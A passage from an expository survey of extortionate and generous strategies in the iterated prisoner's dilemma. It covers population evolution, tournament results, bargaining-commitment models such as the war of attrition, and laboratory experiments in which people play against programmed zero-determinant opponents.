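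The punishment is also limited, because an equalizer can't hold anyone below 1. It can take at most 2 points per round from the cheat, while the victim lost 2.5 per round of cheating. After 100 rounds of cheating, the victim would need 125 rounds of the harshest punishment to take away as much as they lost, but the treaty allows only 100. During those rounds the cheat gets 1 whatever they do, so only the promise of a return to 3 gives them a reason to behave.

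A breach is easy to detect if neither player makes mistakes, because the treaty produces cooperation in every round and a single defection stands out. If players make mistakes, the victim has to watch for longer to tell an accident from a breach.

Above all, the cheater must believe the victim can change strategy. A player who has left a program running unattended poses no threat. Someone who only wants points still has almost nothing to gain from cheating such a program, but someone who wants to finish ahead of the other player can build a lead of 2.5 points per round without giving up any points.

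A strategy that itself punishes defection avoids this problem. Akin calls a strategy good if its user always cooperates after mutual cooperation and the opponent can get 3 or more only when both players get exactly 3. The equalizer is not good in this sense, because a constant defector gets 3 against it. The generous strategy (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4) and tit for tat both are. Without switching strategies, a player using the generous strategy holds a constant defector to 1.89 and gets 0.78. With tit for tat, both players get 1.

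Akin recommends generous strategies against extortioners too, calling them a "credible invitation" to cooperate. If Row is an extortioner with factor 3 and Column plays the generous strategy, Row gets 2.2 and Column gets 1.4. Row could get 3 by switching to steady cooperation, and Column could get 1.91 by always cooperating, but each would prefer the other to give way. Row loses more per round by holding out (0.8, compared with 0.51 for Column), which favours Column a little but doesn't guarantee that Row will be the one to change.

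A more generous Column would lose less by holding out, but would also put less pressure on Row. At the extreme, the generous strategy becomes the equalizer that gives Row a payoff of 3 whatever Row does, so Row has no selfish reason to stop extorting.

### Extortioners among their own kind

So far Row and Column have been the only players. In a population, successful strategies spread because people copy them or because their users have more offspring, so successful players increasingly meet others who play the same way. In a comment on Press and Dyson's exchange with Poundstone, the mathematicians Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak pointed out that if two extortionate players each guarantee themselves twice as much as the other, both get nothing. They also objected to the phrase "evolutionary opponent", because an opponent who adjusts to a single rival is adapting, whereas evolution requires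 a population.

As an example with the earlier numbers, suppose some members of a population extort with factor 3, the rest use the generous strategy with factor 2, and everyone plays everyone else. Each entry is the payoff to the player named on the left.

| | Against an extortioner | Against a generous player |
|---|---|---|
| **Extortioner** | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| **Generous player** | 1.4 | 3.0 |

A generous player earns more than an extortioner would against either type of opponent. But an extortioner can still earn more in a very small group, because they can't play against themselves and so meet mostly generous players. In a population of two, the extortioner gets 2.2 and the generous player gets 1.4, so extortion looks like the strategy to copy. With five or more people, generous players earn more on average, however few of them there are.

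Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found the same dependence on population size when they simulated players who could adopt any memory-one strategy. Players tended to copy those who earned more, and new strategies appeared at random. Extortion did well only in very small populations, and with the payoffs they used, it lost its advantage above about ten players.

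Extortioners still helped other strategies spread in larger populations. When Hilbe and colleagues allowed only constant defection and win-stay lose-shift, whose users cooperate if both players made the same move in the last round, the population could stay stuck in defection for a long time. Extortioners earn as much as defectors in such a population, so they can become common by chance. Win-stay lose-shift players then earn more than the extortioners and take over. Tit for tat also helped populations escape defection in this way.

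Extortion can last if the two sides come from separate populations, since extortioners then never meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues modelled host animals and the microbes that live inside them, with the microbes evolving faster. The microbes gained at first because they adjusted quickly to their hosts. But in the long run the hosts evolved extortion and the microbes cooperated, and in one example the hosts took more than 90% of the gains. When both sides evolved at similar speeds, neither could extort the other. The slower side has the advantage because it doesn't switch to constant defection once its partners cooperate.

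### Generous strategies in populations

Hilbe and colleagues concluded that evolution does not favour zero-determinant strategies as a class in large populations. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that the generous ones are an exception. In their version of the game, a cooperator pays a cost to give the other player a larger benefit. They called a strategy robust if no newcomer could replace it with a probability greater than 1/N, the probability of replacement by chance alone in a population of N.

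They proved that when payoffs only slightly influence who copies whom, a zero-determinant strategy is robust against every possible newcomer exactly when it is generous within limits. Its user must fall short of the mutual-cooperation payoff by more than the opponent does, but by at most (2N − 1)/(N + 1) times as much, where N is the population size. This limit is about 1.73 in a population of 10 and 1.97 in a population of 100, and it always stays below 2. If a strategy is more generous than that, some newcomers can exploit it and spread. In any population of more than two, a generous zero-determinant strategy can replace any zero-determinant strategy whose line does not pass through mutual cooperation.

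Stewart and Plotkin then simulated 1,000 populations of 100 players that all started with extortion and could adopt any zero-determinant strategy. On average, the populations moved to generous strategies. When players could adopt any memory-one strategy, the population spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as it would have by chance. Win-stay lose-shift also did well, but Stewart and Plotkin found a strategy that could replace it.

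All this assumes that a strategy spreads according to the points its users earn. Akin also analysed a population in which strategies spread according to their users' lead over their opponents. Among strategies that enforce upward-sloping lines, the one with the highest number wins if points count, and the one with the lowest number wins if the lead counts. Extortion is the better strategy for a player who cares only about finishing ahead of the opponent.

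### Tournaments

Computer tournaments also rank strategies differently by matches won than by points. In the 2012 tournament, Stewart and Plotkin's extortionate strategy won many matches but few points, while a generous strategy with factor 2 won few matches but scored high. According to Shulman, the generous strategy scored about one percentage point more than generous tit for tat, which sometimes cooperates after the opponent defects, and generous tit for tat scored about five percentage points more than plain tit for tat.

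Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran a much larger tournament with 204 strategies and the usual payoffs. A strategy won a match if it scored more than its opponent.

| Strategy | Rank by points | Points per round | Matches won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained look-up table | 1 | 2.94 | 23% |
| Generous, factor 2 | 31 | 2.72 | 0% |
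| Tit for tat | 69 | 2.64 | 0% |
| Extortionate, factor 2 | 200 | 1.82 | 85% |
| Always defect | 203 | 1.81 | 93% |

The extortionate strategy spent 65% of its rounds in mutual defection. Most opponents in a tournament follow fixed rules, so its poor score is weak evidence of how it would do against a single opponent who adapts.

Knight and colleagues found that the highest-scoring strategies behaved much like extortioners against weak opponents and cooperated with each other. To measure extortion, they estimated from the record of each match how likely a strategy was to cooperate after each of the four possible outcomes of a round, then measured how close those probabilities came to those of an extortionate strategy. The top strategies could vary their behavior because they remembered more than one round or had other ways of adjusting to an opponent, whereas a memory-one extortioner uses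 the same rule against everyone.

Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, tested whether such results depend on who else takes part. They drew random groups from 195 strategies and ran 45,600 tournaments, some with a fixed length, some with random endings and some with occasional accidental flips of moves. No strategy did well in all of them. Zero-determinant strategies did not reach the top ranks. Glynatsi and colleagues attribute this to the strategies trying to exploit every opponent and being unable to return to cooperation with strong ones. Winners showed some extortionate behaviour, though less than most zero-determinant strategies, and usually cooperated about as often as the average participant.

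In the tournaments with a fixed length and no accidents, ten of the fifteen best strategies had been trained by machine against other strategies from the same library. This training included many of the opponents they later met, which makes their high rankings less impressive. Two others in the top fifteen were given the match length and defected in the final two rounds.

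## Two bargainers committed to incompatible demands

Someone who enters a program in a tournament cannot change it once a match has begun. Most bargainers can change their minds, so a firm demand has little effect unless the other side believes they will stick to it. Since the 1950s economists have studied how a bargainer can make a demand believable, and what happens when both sides do.

### Binding oneself

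Schelling (1956) argues in *An Essay on Bargaining* that many prices are usually better for both sides than no deal. At any of these prices, at least one side would have conceded more rather than lose the deal, and the other side knows it, so the logic of the situation doesn't single out a price. A bargainer who can no longer concede has an advantage, which is why Schelling writes that in bargaining "weakness is often strength".

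Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that they won't pay more than $16,000 for it. Any higher price would now cost the buyer more than $21,000 in all, so they really would walk away rather than pay it. A seller who sees the bet, and who prefers $16,000 to no sale, has to accept $16,000.

The seller can still escape by finding the third party and offering a small sum to cancel the bet. The third party should accept, because they collect nothing if the house sells for $16,000. So the harder the third party is to reach or persuade, the stronger the commitment. Schelling's other examples work the same way. Union leaders tell their members that the firm can easily afford $2 an hour, so that they would lose their positions if they settled for less. A government negotiates under a law that its legislature will not be back in time to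 change. A program that its owner cannot alter would commit the owner equally well.

A bargainer can also use its reputation, instead of a bet, to commit to a demand. A union that deals with many employers can argue that a concession to one would weaken it against all the others, while an employer with a single plant cannot make this argument. The argument works only if outsiders can see both the original demand and the final settlement, so the employer may try to keep the talks secret.

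Committing to a demand is dangerous because both sides can do it. Schelling imagines a culture in which saying "cross my heart" binds the speaker absolutely. Whoever says it first wins, because the other can only accept or lose the deal. But if the two bargain by letter, both may sign binding letters before either one arrives, and then neither can accept the other's terms. A person known to be unreachable does better here, since no message can stop them from committing.

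### Choosing a threat

A threat raises the same problem when carrying it out would hurt the person who made it. Nobody has a reason to start a ruinous strike after the threat of one has failed, so the threat works only if the threatener is bound to it. Nash set this problem aside in 1953 and asked which threats two people would choose if both were bound to carry them out. They choose their threats independently, and the payoffs from carrying out both threats become their disagreement payoffs. They then divide the gains over those payoffs by Nash's bargaining rule.

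If the players can pay each other, the rule gives each of them their disagreement payoff plus half of what remains. Rearranged, that is half of the largest possible total, plus or minus half of the difference between the disagreement payoffs. Only the difference matters, so a threat that hurts the threatener is still worth making if it hurts the other side more. Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, give an example:

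| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays top** | 2, 1 | −1, −2 |
| **Row plays bottom** | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |

Under Nash's theory, Row gets 2 and Column gets 1. The largest total is 3 and each player can guarantee only 0 alone, which suggests 1.5 each, but Row can threaten to play top, which leaves Row 1 point ahead of Column whatever Column does. Column can make Row lose 1 by playing right, but Column then loses 2.

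In the usual prisoner's dilemma both players threaten to defect. Neither can get ahead of the other that way, and each receives 3.

### One patient player with a reputation

A bargainer who isn't committed to a demand may still profit if others suspect that they are. For example, suppose a landlord meets a new tenant every month to divide a sum of 10. Both write down a claim at the same time, in whole numbers from 1 to 9. If the claims add up to 10 or less, each gets what they claimed, and otherwise both get nothing. Each new tenant knows all the landlord's past claims. The landlord would most like to be committed to claiming 9, because a tenant who is sure of this claims 1.

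Suppose the tenants initially think there is a 1% chance that this landlord always claims 9. A tenant who thinks a claim of 9 is more than 8/9 likely will claim 1, since a higher claim would earn at most 9 and would succeed less than one time in nine. So a tenant who claims more than 1 must think a claim of 9 is at most 8/9 likely. If the landlord then claims 9, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability that the landlord always does so by at least 9/8. Starting from 1%, that probability can grow by this factor at most 39 times without passing 100%. An ordinary landlord who claims 9 every month therefore fails to get it in at most 39 months, however long the game lasts. If the landlord values a point next month at 0.999 points now, claiming 9 every month is worth at least 8.6 a month on average.

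Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved the general result for a long-lived player who would most like to commit to a single strategy. If opponents give any positive probability to the player being someone who always uses that strategy, then the player's payoff in every Nash equilibrium exceeds a bound that approaches the payoff from open commitment as the player becomes more patient.

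The result depends on opponents who play only once and so have no reason to hold out for better terms later. It also doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, where a one-time opponent defects regardless of the other player's reputation.

The guarantee is much weaker when the opponent is also long-lived. *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) explains that a long-lived opponent can't tell which kind of stubborn player they face. Someone who has claimed 9 every month so far might be a vindictive type who will later punish the opponent even for giving in. If the two players are equally patient, the folk theorem usually applies again, and a reputation no longer determines how they divide the gains.

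### Why both sides take a stand

*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) describes Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, in which an attempt to commit may fail. Both sides make a demand, and each then privately learns how much it would lose by backing down. If both would lose too much, the talks collapse.

A simplified version shows why sensible people would run this risk. Two people are dividing 10, and each may demand 8. Anyone who does so has a probability q of being unable to back down. If only one person is stuck, that person gets 8 and the other gets 2. If both are stuck, they get nothing. If neither is stuck, whether or not anyone demanded 8, they settle on 5 each.

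Taking a stand can only help if the other person doesn't take one. If the other person does, being stuck gains 3 when they can still back down and loses 2 when they can't, so taking a stand is worth it on average as long as q is below 0.6. At q = 0.5, both take a stand, the talks fail a quarter of the time, and each person expects 3.75 instead of 5. Making commitment less reliable makes failures rarer but doesn't eliminate them, because a bargainer who will probably be able to back down has even less reason not to take a stand. Crawford found the same in the full model, where every equilibrium includes some chance of disagreement when a high cost of backing down is unlikely.

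Other assumptions lead to quick agreement. In Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (2023), the penalty for backing down grows the further a player retreats, and the two can make new demands if neither retreats. A harsh demand can then backfire, because an opponent who would have to give up a great deal will stand firm. Dutta assumes that bargainers who know each other well will drop a plan if both prefer another available one, and shows that they then agree at once. As the penalties become very large, only one division remains possible, in which the two sides' patience and penalties determine the ratio of their gains. This is a solution Ehud Kalai proposed in 1977, and it can differ from Nash's.

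### The war of attrition

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) removes the penalty for backing down and relies only on each player's doubt about whether the other will ever back down. Two players divide a pie of size 1. Each player has a small probability of being immovable, meaning that they always demand a certain share and never accept less. A player who isn't immovable is rational and may pretend to be immovable.

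A rational player who makes a softer offer reveals that they were only pretending to be immovable, which Levin (2006), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, says "basically means admitting defeat". The opponent might still be immovable and has no reason to take less than their original demand, so the exposed player does best to accept it immediately. Abreu and Gul proved that, when both players can make offers often enough, each has only two choices at any moment, to hold out or to accept the other's terms. Economists call such a contest a war of attrition.

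Rational players concede at random times, and the rate at which one side concedes has to keep the other side indifferent between conceding now and waiting. Suppose sides i and j demand shares that add up to more than 1. If j concedes, j gets 1 − i's demand. Waiting a moment longer costs j that amount multiplied by j's discount rate, the speed at which a delayed payoff loses value. But i may concede in that moment, and then j gets their own demand, which is better by the sum of the demands minus 1. The cost and the expected benefit are equal when

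i's concession rate = (j's discount rate) × (1 − i's demand) / (sum of the demands − 1).

If i conceded faster than this, j would wait and never concede. If i conceded more slowly, j would give in at once.

Suppose both demand 0.6, each is immovable with probability 0.01, and both have a discount rate of 0.05 per month. Each concedes at a rate of 0.05 × 0.4/0.2 = 0.10 per month, and the first concession comes after about five months on average. After 46 months, the probability that a given side is still holding out has fallen to 0.01, so anyone still holding out must be immovable. The probability that the two never agree is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000.

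A rational player is willing to concede at the start and take 0.4, so each player's expected share is 0.4. These shares add up to 0.8, and delay destroys the remaining fifth of the pie. Making both players more patient doesn't reduce this loss. If both discount rates are halved to 0.025, concessions come half as often and the contest lasts twice as long on average, but each unit of delay destroys half as much.

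If one side is more impatient, with a discount rate of 0.10 against the other's 0.05, the formula now gives a concession rate of 0.20 for the patient side and 0.10 for the impatient side. The patient side concedes faster because each side's rate has to keep the other willing to wait, and an impatient opponent will wait only if a concession is likely to come soon.

At these rates, all rational players on the patient side would have conceded after 23 months, and those on the impatient side only after 46. This can't be an equilibrium, because after 23 months a rational impatient player would know that the opponent would never concede, and so would give in at once. Just before then, a rational patient player would stop conceding and wait for the other side to give in. In equilibrium, the rational players on both sides must therefore finish conceding at the same time.

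This happens only if the impatient side concedes at the start with probability 0.9. If it doesn't concede then, the chance that it is immovable jumps from 0.01 to 0.1 and also reaches 1 after 23 months. The patient side expects 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. The impatient side still expects 0.4, so only about 0.02 is lost to delay. If the probability of being immovable were one in a million on each side, the impatient side would concede immediately 99.9% of the time.

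### How much to demand

Players in Abreu and Gul's model also choose which immovable type to imitate, and demanding too much can turn a strong position into a weak one. Suppose the patient player in the last example demands 0.8 and the impatient player demands 0.5. The patient player's concession rate is then 0.10 × 0.2/0.3, about 0.067, and the impatient player's is 0.05 × 0.5/0.3, about 0.083. The patient player now has to concede at the start with probability 0.6 and expects only 0.5. This happens because conceding to a demand of 0.8 gives the impatient player only 0.2, so that player loses little by waiting.

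When immovable players are very rare, the patient player in this example can count on almost two thirds of the pie. A patient player who demands 2/3 has the higher concession rate against any incompatible demand, so the other side almost always gives in immediately. The impatient player can secure almost one third in the same way by demanding 1/3. In general, each side's share is the other side's discount rate divided by the sum of the two discount rates. Alternating offers give almost the same split when both players can reply after the same short delay.

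When one player takes longer than the other to answer an offer, the difference in delay changes the division in the alternating-offers model, even if both delays are tiny. It has no effect in the war of attrition, because a player who still looks immovable gains nothing from a quick answer.

Abreu and Gul's result holds only if rational players can imitate enough different immovable types. If both players are equally patient and 0.6 is the only demand that anyone could be immovable about, delay destroys a fifth of the pie however rare immovable players are. The two players' probabilities of being immovable must also be of similar size. A player who is far more likely than the opponent to be immovable gets almost the largest demand that an immovable player might plausibly make. The result can also fail if some stubborn players would secretly accept, say, 80% of what they demand. Rational players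 could then test the opponent with offers below the opponent's demand, and the order and timing of offers could matter again.

Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* studies bargainers who try to commit before the talks but may later find that they are not bound. As the commitments weaken, every equilibrium approaches a version of Nash's solution that can weight the two sides unequally. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested Abreu and Gul's model in the laboratory and added obstinate bargainers to the game. The other participants imitated them, broadly as the theory predicts.

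### Bargaining while the game goes on

In these models the players receive nothing until they agree, whereas in a repeated game they earn payoffs in every round and can hurt each other while they wait. Abreu and Pearce study a repeated game in which the players can sign a contract at any time that fixes all later payoffs. A small fraction of players are stubborn. They announce what they demand and how they will act until they get it, and rational players can imitate them.

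The rule for concessions is the same as before, except that a player who holds out now gives up the difference between the other side's offer and what they receive in the meantime. Suppose Row and Column can share 10 per round once they sign a contract, and get 0 each until then. Row demands 7 and Column demands 5. Both have the discount rate r, and each is stubborn with probability 0.01. By waiting, Column gives up 3 per round for the chance of 2 more, so Row concedes at rate 1.5r. Row gives up 5 per round for the chance of 2 more, so Column concedes at rate 2.5r. Because Row concedes more slowly, it is the weaker side and gives in at once with probability 0.84.

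If Row holds Column's payoff at −4 until they agree, Column loses 7 per round by waiting, and Row's concession rate rises to 3.5r. Column becomes the weaker side and gives in at once with probability 0.73.

With this threat, Row's demand of 7 is stronger than any demand above 3 that Column could make in return. If Column asks for 3 + x, Row's rate is 7r/x and Column's is (7 − x)r/x. Similarly, Column can hold out successfully for 3. At that division each side gains 7 over what it gets while waiting, and equal gains are also the condition for Nash's solution when people divide money. Each player wants waiting to be worse for the other and better for themselves, so the best threats are the same ones that Nash's theory recommends.

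In the prisoner's dilemma, this gives an advantage to a player who demands a contract for 3 each and defects until the other signs. Suppose the opponent is an extortioner who also defects while waiting, but demands 3.73 for itself and 1.91 for the first player, the payoffs that an extortion factor of 3 would bring. By holding out, the extortioner gives up 2 per round for the chance of another 0.73, while the first player gives up 0.91 for the chance of another 1.09. The first player's concession rate is 2.75r and the extortioner's is 0.83r. If each is stubborn with probability 0.01, the extortioner gives in immediately 96% of the time. If both demand extortionate terms, each concedes at a rate of r/2 and expects 1.91, more than the 1 each that two extortioners get when neither ever gives way.

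Abreu and Pearce proved that, as stubborn players become rare at a similar rate on both sides, the payoffs in every equilibrium approach those of Nash's theory with threats. The result doesn't require especially patient players, and it holds even if some stubborn players follow plans in which their demands change over time or respond to the opponent's moves. A player can secure almost the whole Nash share by asking for it in every round and carrying out the Nash threat until the other side accepts.

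Abreu and Pearce add in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* that enforcing threats is much less of a problem here than in Nash's model. A rational player carries out the threat round by round because stopping would reveal that the player was only pretending to be stubborn.

The theorem requires that one of the stubborn types on each side use exactly Nash's demand and threat, and that no stubborn player pretend to be a different stubborn type. The most important condition is the contract. Without it, a player who gives in has no guarantee of receiving the promised share in later rounds, and once both players have shown that they are rational, they are back in an ordinary repeated game, where the folk theorem again allows almost any division.

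## People playing against programmed extortionate opponents

Press and Dyson expected that an opponent who merely adapts would give in to extortion, while one with a theory of mind would hold out for better terms. People are capable of both, so researchers have tested which they do by having volunteers play for money against extortionate computer programs, and against each other in games where extortion might be profitable.

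### Sixty students and four programs

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, recruited 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four zero-determinant programs. The game used the usual payoffs at 10 cents a point, so mutual cooperation paid €0.30 each per round and mutual defection €0.10. The students didn't know how many rounds there would be, and the instructions didn't specify whether the opponent was a person or a computer.

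| Program | Factor | Probabilities of cooperating | Students | Program's earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 3 | 0.69, 0, 0.54, 0 | 16 | €0.192 |
| Mild extortion | 1.5 | 0.86, 0, 0.79, 0 | 14 | €0.208 |
| Mild generosity | 1.5 | 1, 0.08, 1, 0.15 | 14 | €0.235 |
| Strong generosity | 3 | 1, 0.18, 1, 0.36 | 16 | €0.237 |

The probabilities are in the usual order, from the program's point of view. The extortionate programs opened by defecting and the generous ones by cooperating. Against all four, a student earns most by cooperating in every round. Against strong extortion, the student then earns about 19 cents a round and the program 37, while against a generous program both earn 30.

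The programs controlled the payoffs much as the theory predicts, even in games of only 60 rounds. The strong extortion program earned 9.2 cents a round more than the payoff for mutual defection, and the students who faced it earned about 2.8 cents more than that payoff. The two extortionate programs earned more than their opponents and the two generous programs earned less than theirs, but the generous programs together earned 18% more than the extortionate ones.

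They did so because the students cooperated with them twice as often, in 68% of rounds compared with 34%. Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. Cooperation with the extortionate programs rose from 30% to 40%, which could be due to chance. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students playing extortionate programs refused to cooperate, compared with one of the 30 playing generous ones.

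Cooperating 10% less often cost a student 1.1 cents a round and the strong extortioner 2.9 cents. Students who faced strong extortion earned €7.65 from the game on average, but would have earned about €11.40 if they had cooperated steadily. They also received €10 for turning up.

### Punishment or habit

Hilbe and colleagues interpret this as costly punishment by people who care about fairness. The generous programs were just as random as the extortionate ones and rewarded cooperation about as well, so difficulty in learning doesn't explain why students cooperated with one kind and not the other. More than half of the students also said afterwards that equality affected their decisions.

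But students could also have produced much of this gap by roughly copying their opponent's last move. They cooperated 81% of the time after the opponent had cooperated and 22% of the time after it had defected. A student who cooperated at those rates against all four programs would cooperate in about 37% of rounds with the extortionate programs and 63% with the generous ones. Extortionate programs defect often and never cooperate after mutual defection, so a person who roughly copies them soon falls into repeated mutual defection. The two rates come from the same data, so this calculation is not an independent test. Still, it shows that much of the gap could arise even if students neither noticed the extortion nor tried to punish it.

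McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, reanalysed the students' decisions. They found that learning aimed only at one's own payoff doesn't explain the behaviour when payoff and fairness conflict. This is evidence against the player in Press and Dyson's simulations, who adapts only to increase their own payoff, but the students' behaviour could equally reflect a habit of reciprocating or a wish to punish.

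### When people know that they face a program

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, suspected that the German students had too little time to learn and that they thought they might be playing a person. The new experiment had 256 students at Zhejiang University in China play either the strong extortionate or the strong generous program from the earlier experiment. Half played about 60 rounds and half about 500. Half knew that the opponent was a fixed computer program, while the rest heard only that they had a fixed opponent. Each combination of program, length and information had 32 students.

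| | About 60 rounds | About 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Students did not know** | Generosity earned more | Generosity earned more |
| **Students knew** | No clear difference | Extortion earned more |

If students cooperate equally often with both programs, the extortionate one earns more. It gets 3.73 points a round from someone who always cooperates and 1 from someone who always defects, while the generous program gets 3 and 0.69. In the long game with informed students, cooperation was about equal, at 68% with the extortionate program and 65% with the generous one. The extortionate program averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous one 2.26. Over the last 60 rounds, the extortionate program averaged 3.13, more than the 3 points from mutual cooperation. Based on the relation each program enforces between the two players' scores, students averaged about 1.65 over the whole game against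 the extortionate program and 2.75 against the generous one.

A long game alone did not make people give in. When students did not know that they faced a program, their cooperation with the extortionate one fell over the 500 rounds. In a game of 60 rounds, people did not give in even when they knew that they faced a program.

It is less clear why knowledge mattered. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine. But someone who knows that the opponent is a fixed program also knows that punishing it won't change what it does. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the informed students learned at the same time that their opponent was a machine and that its strategy was fixed. Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would behave the same way towards a human who followed a fixed strategy.

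### How refusal can pay

Refusing extortion can be profitable when the extortioner adjusts the terms, and *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) identifies which strategies achieve this. It reverses Press and Dyson's setting, so that the extortioner adapts by changing χ while the other player keeps a fixed memory-one strategy. The paper calls the fixed strategy unbending if φ, which sets how strongly the extortioner reacts, has no effect on either player's payoff, and the extortioner's payoff falls whenever χ rises. An extortioner who wants more points will then keep lowering χ towards 1, where the two players earn the same.

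The generous strategy (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4) is unbending. An extortioner with factor χ gets a payoff of 1 + 2χ/(2χ − 1) against it, by the same calculation that gave 2.2 for χ = 3, and this payoff falls as χ grows.

| Extortion factor χ | Extortioner's payoff if the other always cooperates | Extortioner's payoff against the generous strategy | Generous player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
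| 2 | 3.50 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 2.11 | 1.22 |

At χ = 3, the generous player gets 0.51 a round less than by always cooperating. If the extortioner eventually comes down to χ = 1, the generous player gets 1.09 a round more than it would have by giving in, so each round on equal terms makes up for the loss from about two rounds of resistance.

With the usual payoffs, every zero-determinant strategy with an upward-sloping line and an equal-payoff point above 1 is unbending. Equalizers are not, because they give the extortioner the same payoff at every χ. Some strategies that enforce no straight-line relation are also unbending, such as the PSO Gambler, (1, 0.52, 0, 0.12), which researchers found through a computer search for high-scoring strategies. Against an extortioner with χ = 2, it gets 1.5 points a round and the extortioner gets 2. In simulations reported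 in *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024), the share of PSO Gamblers stayed almost constant even when extortioners used a higher χ.

The result holds only if the extortioner cares about points rather than finishing ahead and can change strategy, and if the unbending player holds out long enough. Chen and Fu let both players adapt at different speeds. As the extortioner's speed falls to zero, their model reduces to Press and Dyson's, in which the other player gives in.

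The extortioner might also try other strategies. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (Chen and Fu, 2023) studies an adapting player who can choose any probability of cooperating after the other player cooperates, and any probability after the other defects. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other's by b. Against unbending zero-determinant strategies, the adapting player always ends up cooperating after the other cooperates. Against strategies like the PSO Gambler, doing so is the best reply if b is at least about 1.62 times c, but a player who improves in small steps may still get stuck always defecting.

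The German students' behaviour created a similar incentive. Strong extortion earned 19.2 cents a round against them, mild extortion earned 20.8, and the generous programs earned even more. The programs couldn't learn, but an extortioner that learned from these results would have lowered its demands.

### Extortioners who would not back down

In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) let people play the extortioner. They paired 102 students in Kiel for 49 rounds at the same 10 cents a point. In 18 pairs, one randomly chosen player could win a €10 bonus by earning at least 10% more than the partner, and both players knew who had been chosen. In another 18 pairs, either player could win the bonus, and the remaining 15 pairs had no bonus.

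| | No bonus | Bonus for one player | Bonus for either player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 55% | 35% | 35% |
| Rounds of mutual defection | 24% | 46% | 45% |
| Earnings per round, without bonus | €0.231 | €0.189 | €0.190 |

In 18 pairs, only one player could win the bonus. Ten of these players got the 10% lead, while only two of their partners did. Becks and Milinski classed some of the leaders as extortioners because their partners earned more by cooperating more, and the leaders gained more from that cooperation than the partners did. The partners often defected in response, but this didn't get them better terms. In the pairs where only one player could win the bonus, all but one of the extortioners were less likely to return cooperation in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30.

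Extortioners earned less from the game alone than the generous players in the pairs without a bonus, but much more once the bonus was included. The bonus was worth more than the roughly €9 that an average player in those pairs earned in 49 rounds, so finishing ahead mattered more than earning points, and a partner's refusal to cooperate put little pressure on them. Partners were less willing to play with extortioners again. On a scale from 1 (very much like to play again with this partner) to 7 (not at all), extortioners in the pairs where only one player was eligible for the bonus scored 5.1, while generous players in the pairs without a bonus scored 2.0.

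Becks and Milinski acknowledge that this behaviour is not strict extortion in Press and Dyson's sense. They also chose which players to analyse partly by how the game turned out, so the main evidence is the difference between the randomly assigned groups.

### Replaceable partners

Being able to replace a partner also gives a player bargaining power. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016), 167 German students played in groups for 60 rounds. In each group, one "double player" played separate prisoner's dilemmas with two "single players". In 17 groups the partners stayed the same. The other 29 groups had a third single player who sat idle and earned nothing, and after every ten rounds the double player could exchange an active partner for the idle one.

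Without replacement, a single player can always get at least 10 cents a round by defecting. With replacement, a single player who defects may end up idle, so the guaranteed payoff falls to zero. The double player loses little by dropping someone, because another partner is waiting. By the folk theorem, the most that a patient double player could get in equilibrium rises from about 43 cents per game per round to almost 50. At that upper limit, the double player defects nearly all the time while both partners cooperate.

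| | Without replacement | With replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Double player's earnings per game and round | €0.207 | €0.243 |
| Active single players' earnings per round | €0.188 | €0.194 |
| Double players classed as extortioners | 1 of 17 | 13 of 29 |

Hilbe and colleagues classified double players as extortioners if they cooperated at least 10% less than their partners and their most cooperative partner earned more than their least cooperative one. Such a player rewards cooperation without fully returning it. With replacement available, extortioners cooperated in 37% of rounds and their partners in 59%. The extortioners earned 27.1 cents and their partners 16.1, while both sides averaged 22.1 cents in the groups without an extortioner.

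Single players who cooperated in half of the rounds or fewer were replaced 51% of the time, compared with 17% for those who cooperated more. Hilbe and colleagues report that only a few single players tried to oppose an extortioner, and that those who did were typically soon replaced.

The 5-cent gap between extortioners and other double players may overstate what extortion earned, because the researchers sorted players by how the game had gone. Being able to replace a partner was worth 3.6 cents per game and round to the double player, and this estimate is firmer because it compares separate groups of players. Even so, 16 of the 29 double players who could replace a partner did not become extortioners, and the highest earner made 34.3 cents, far below the theoretical limit.

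### Extortion as part of an equilibrium

In the usual game, extortion isn't part of an equilibrium unless something commits the extortioner to its strategy. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) tested whether extortion between people works when reputation provides that commitment.

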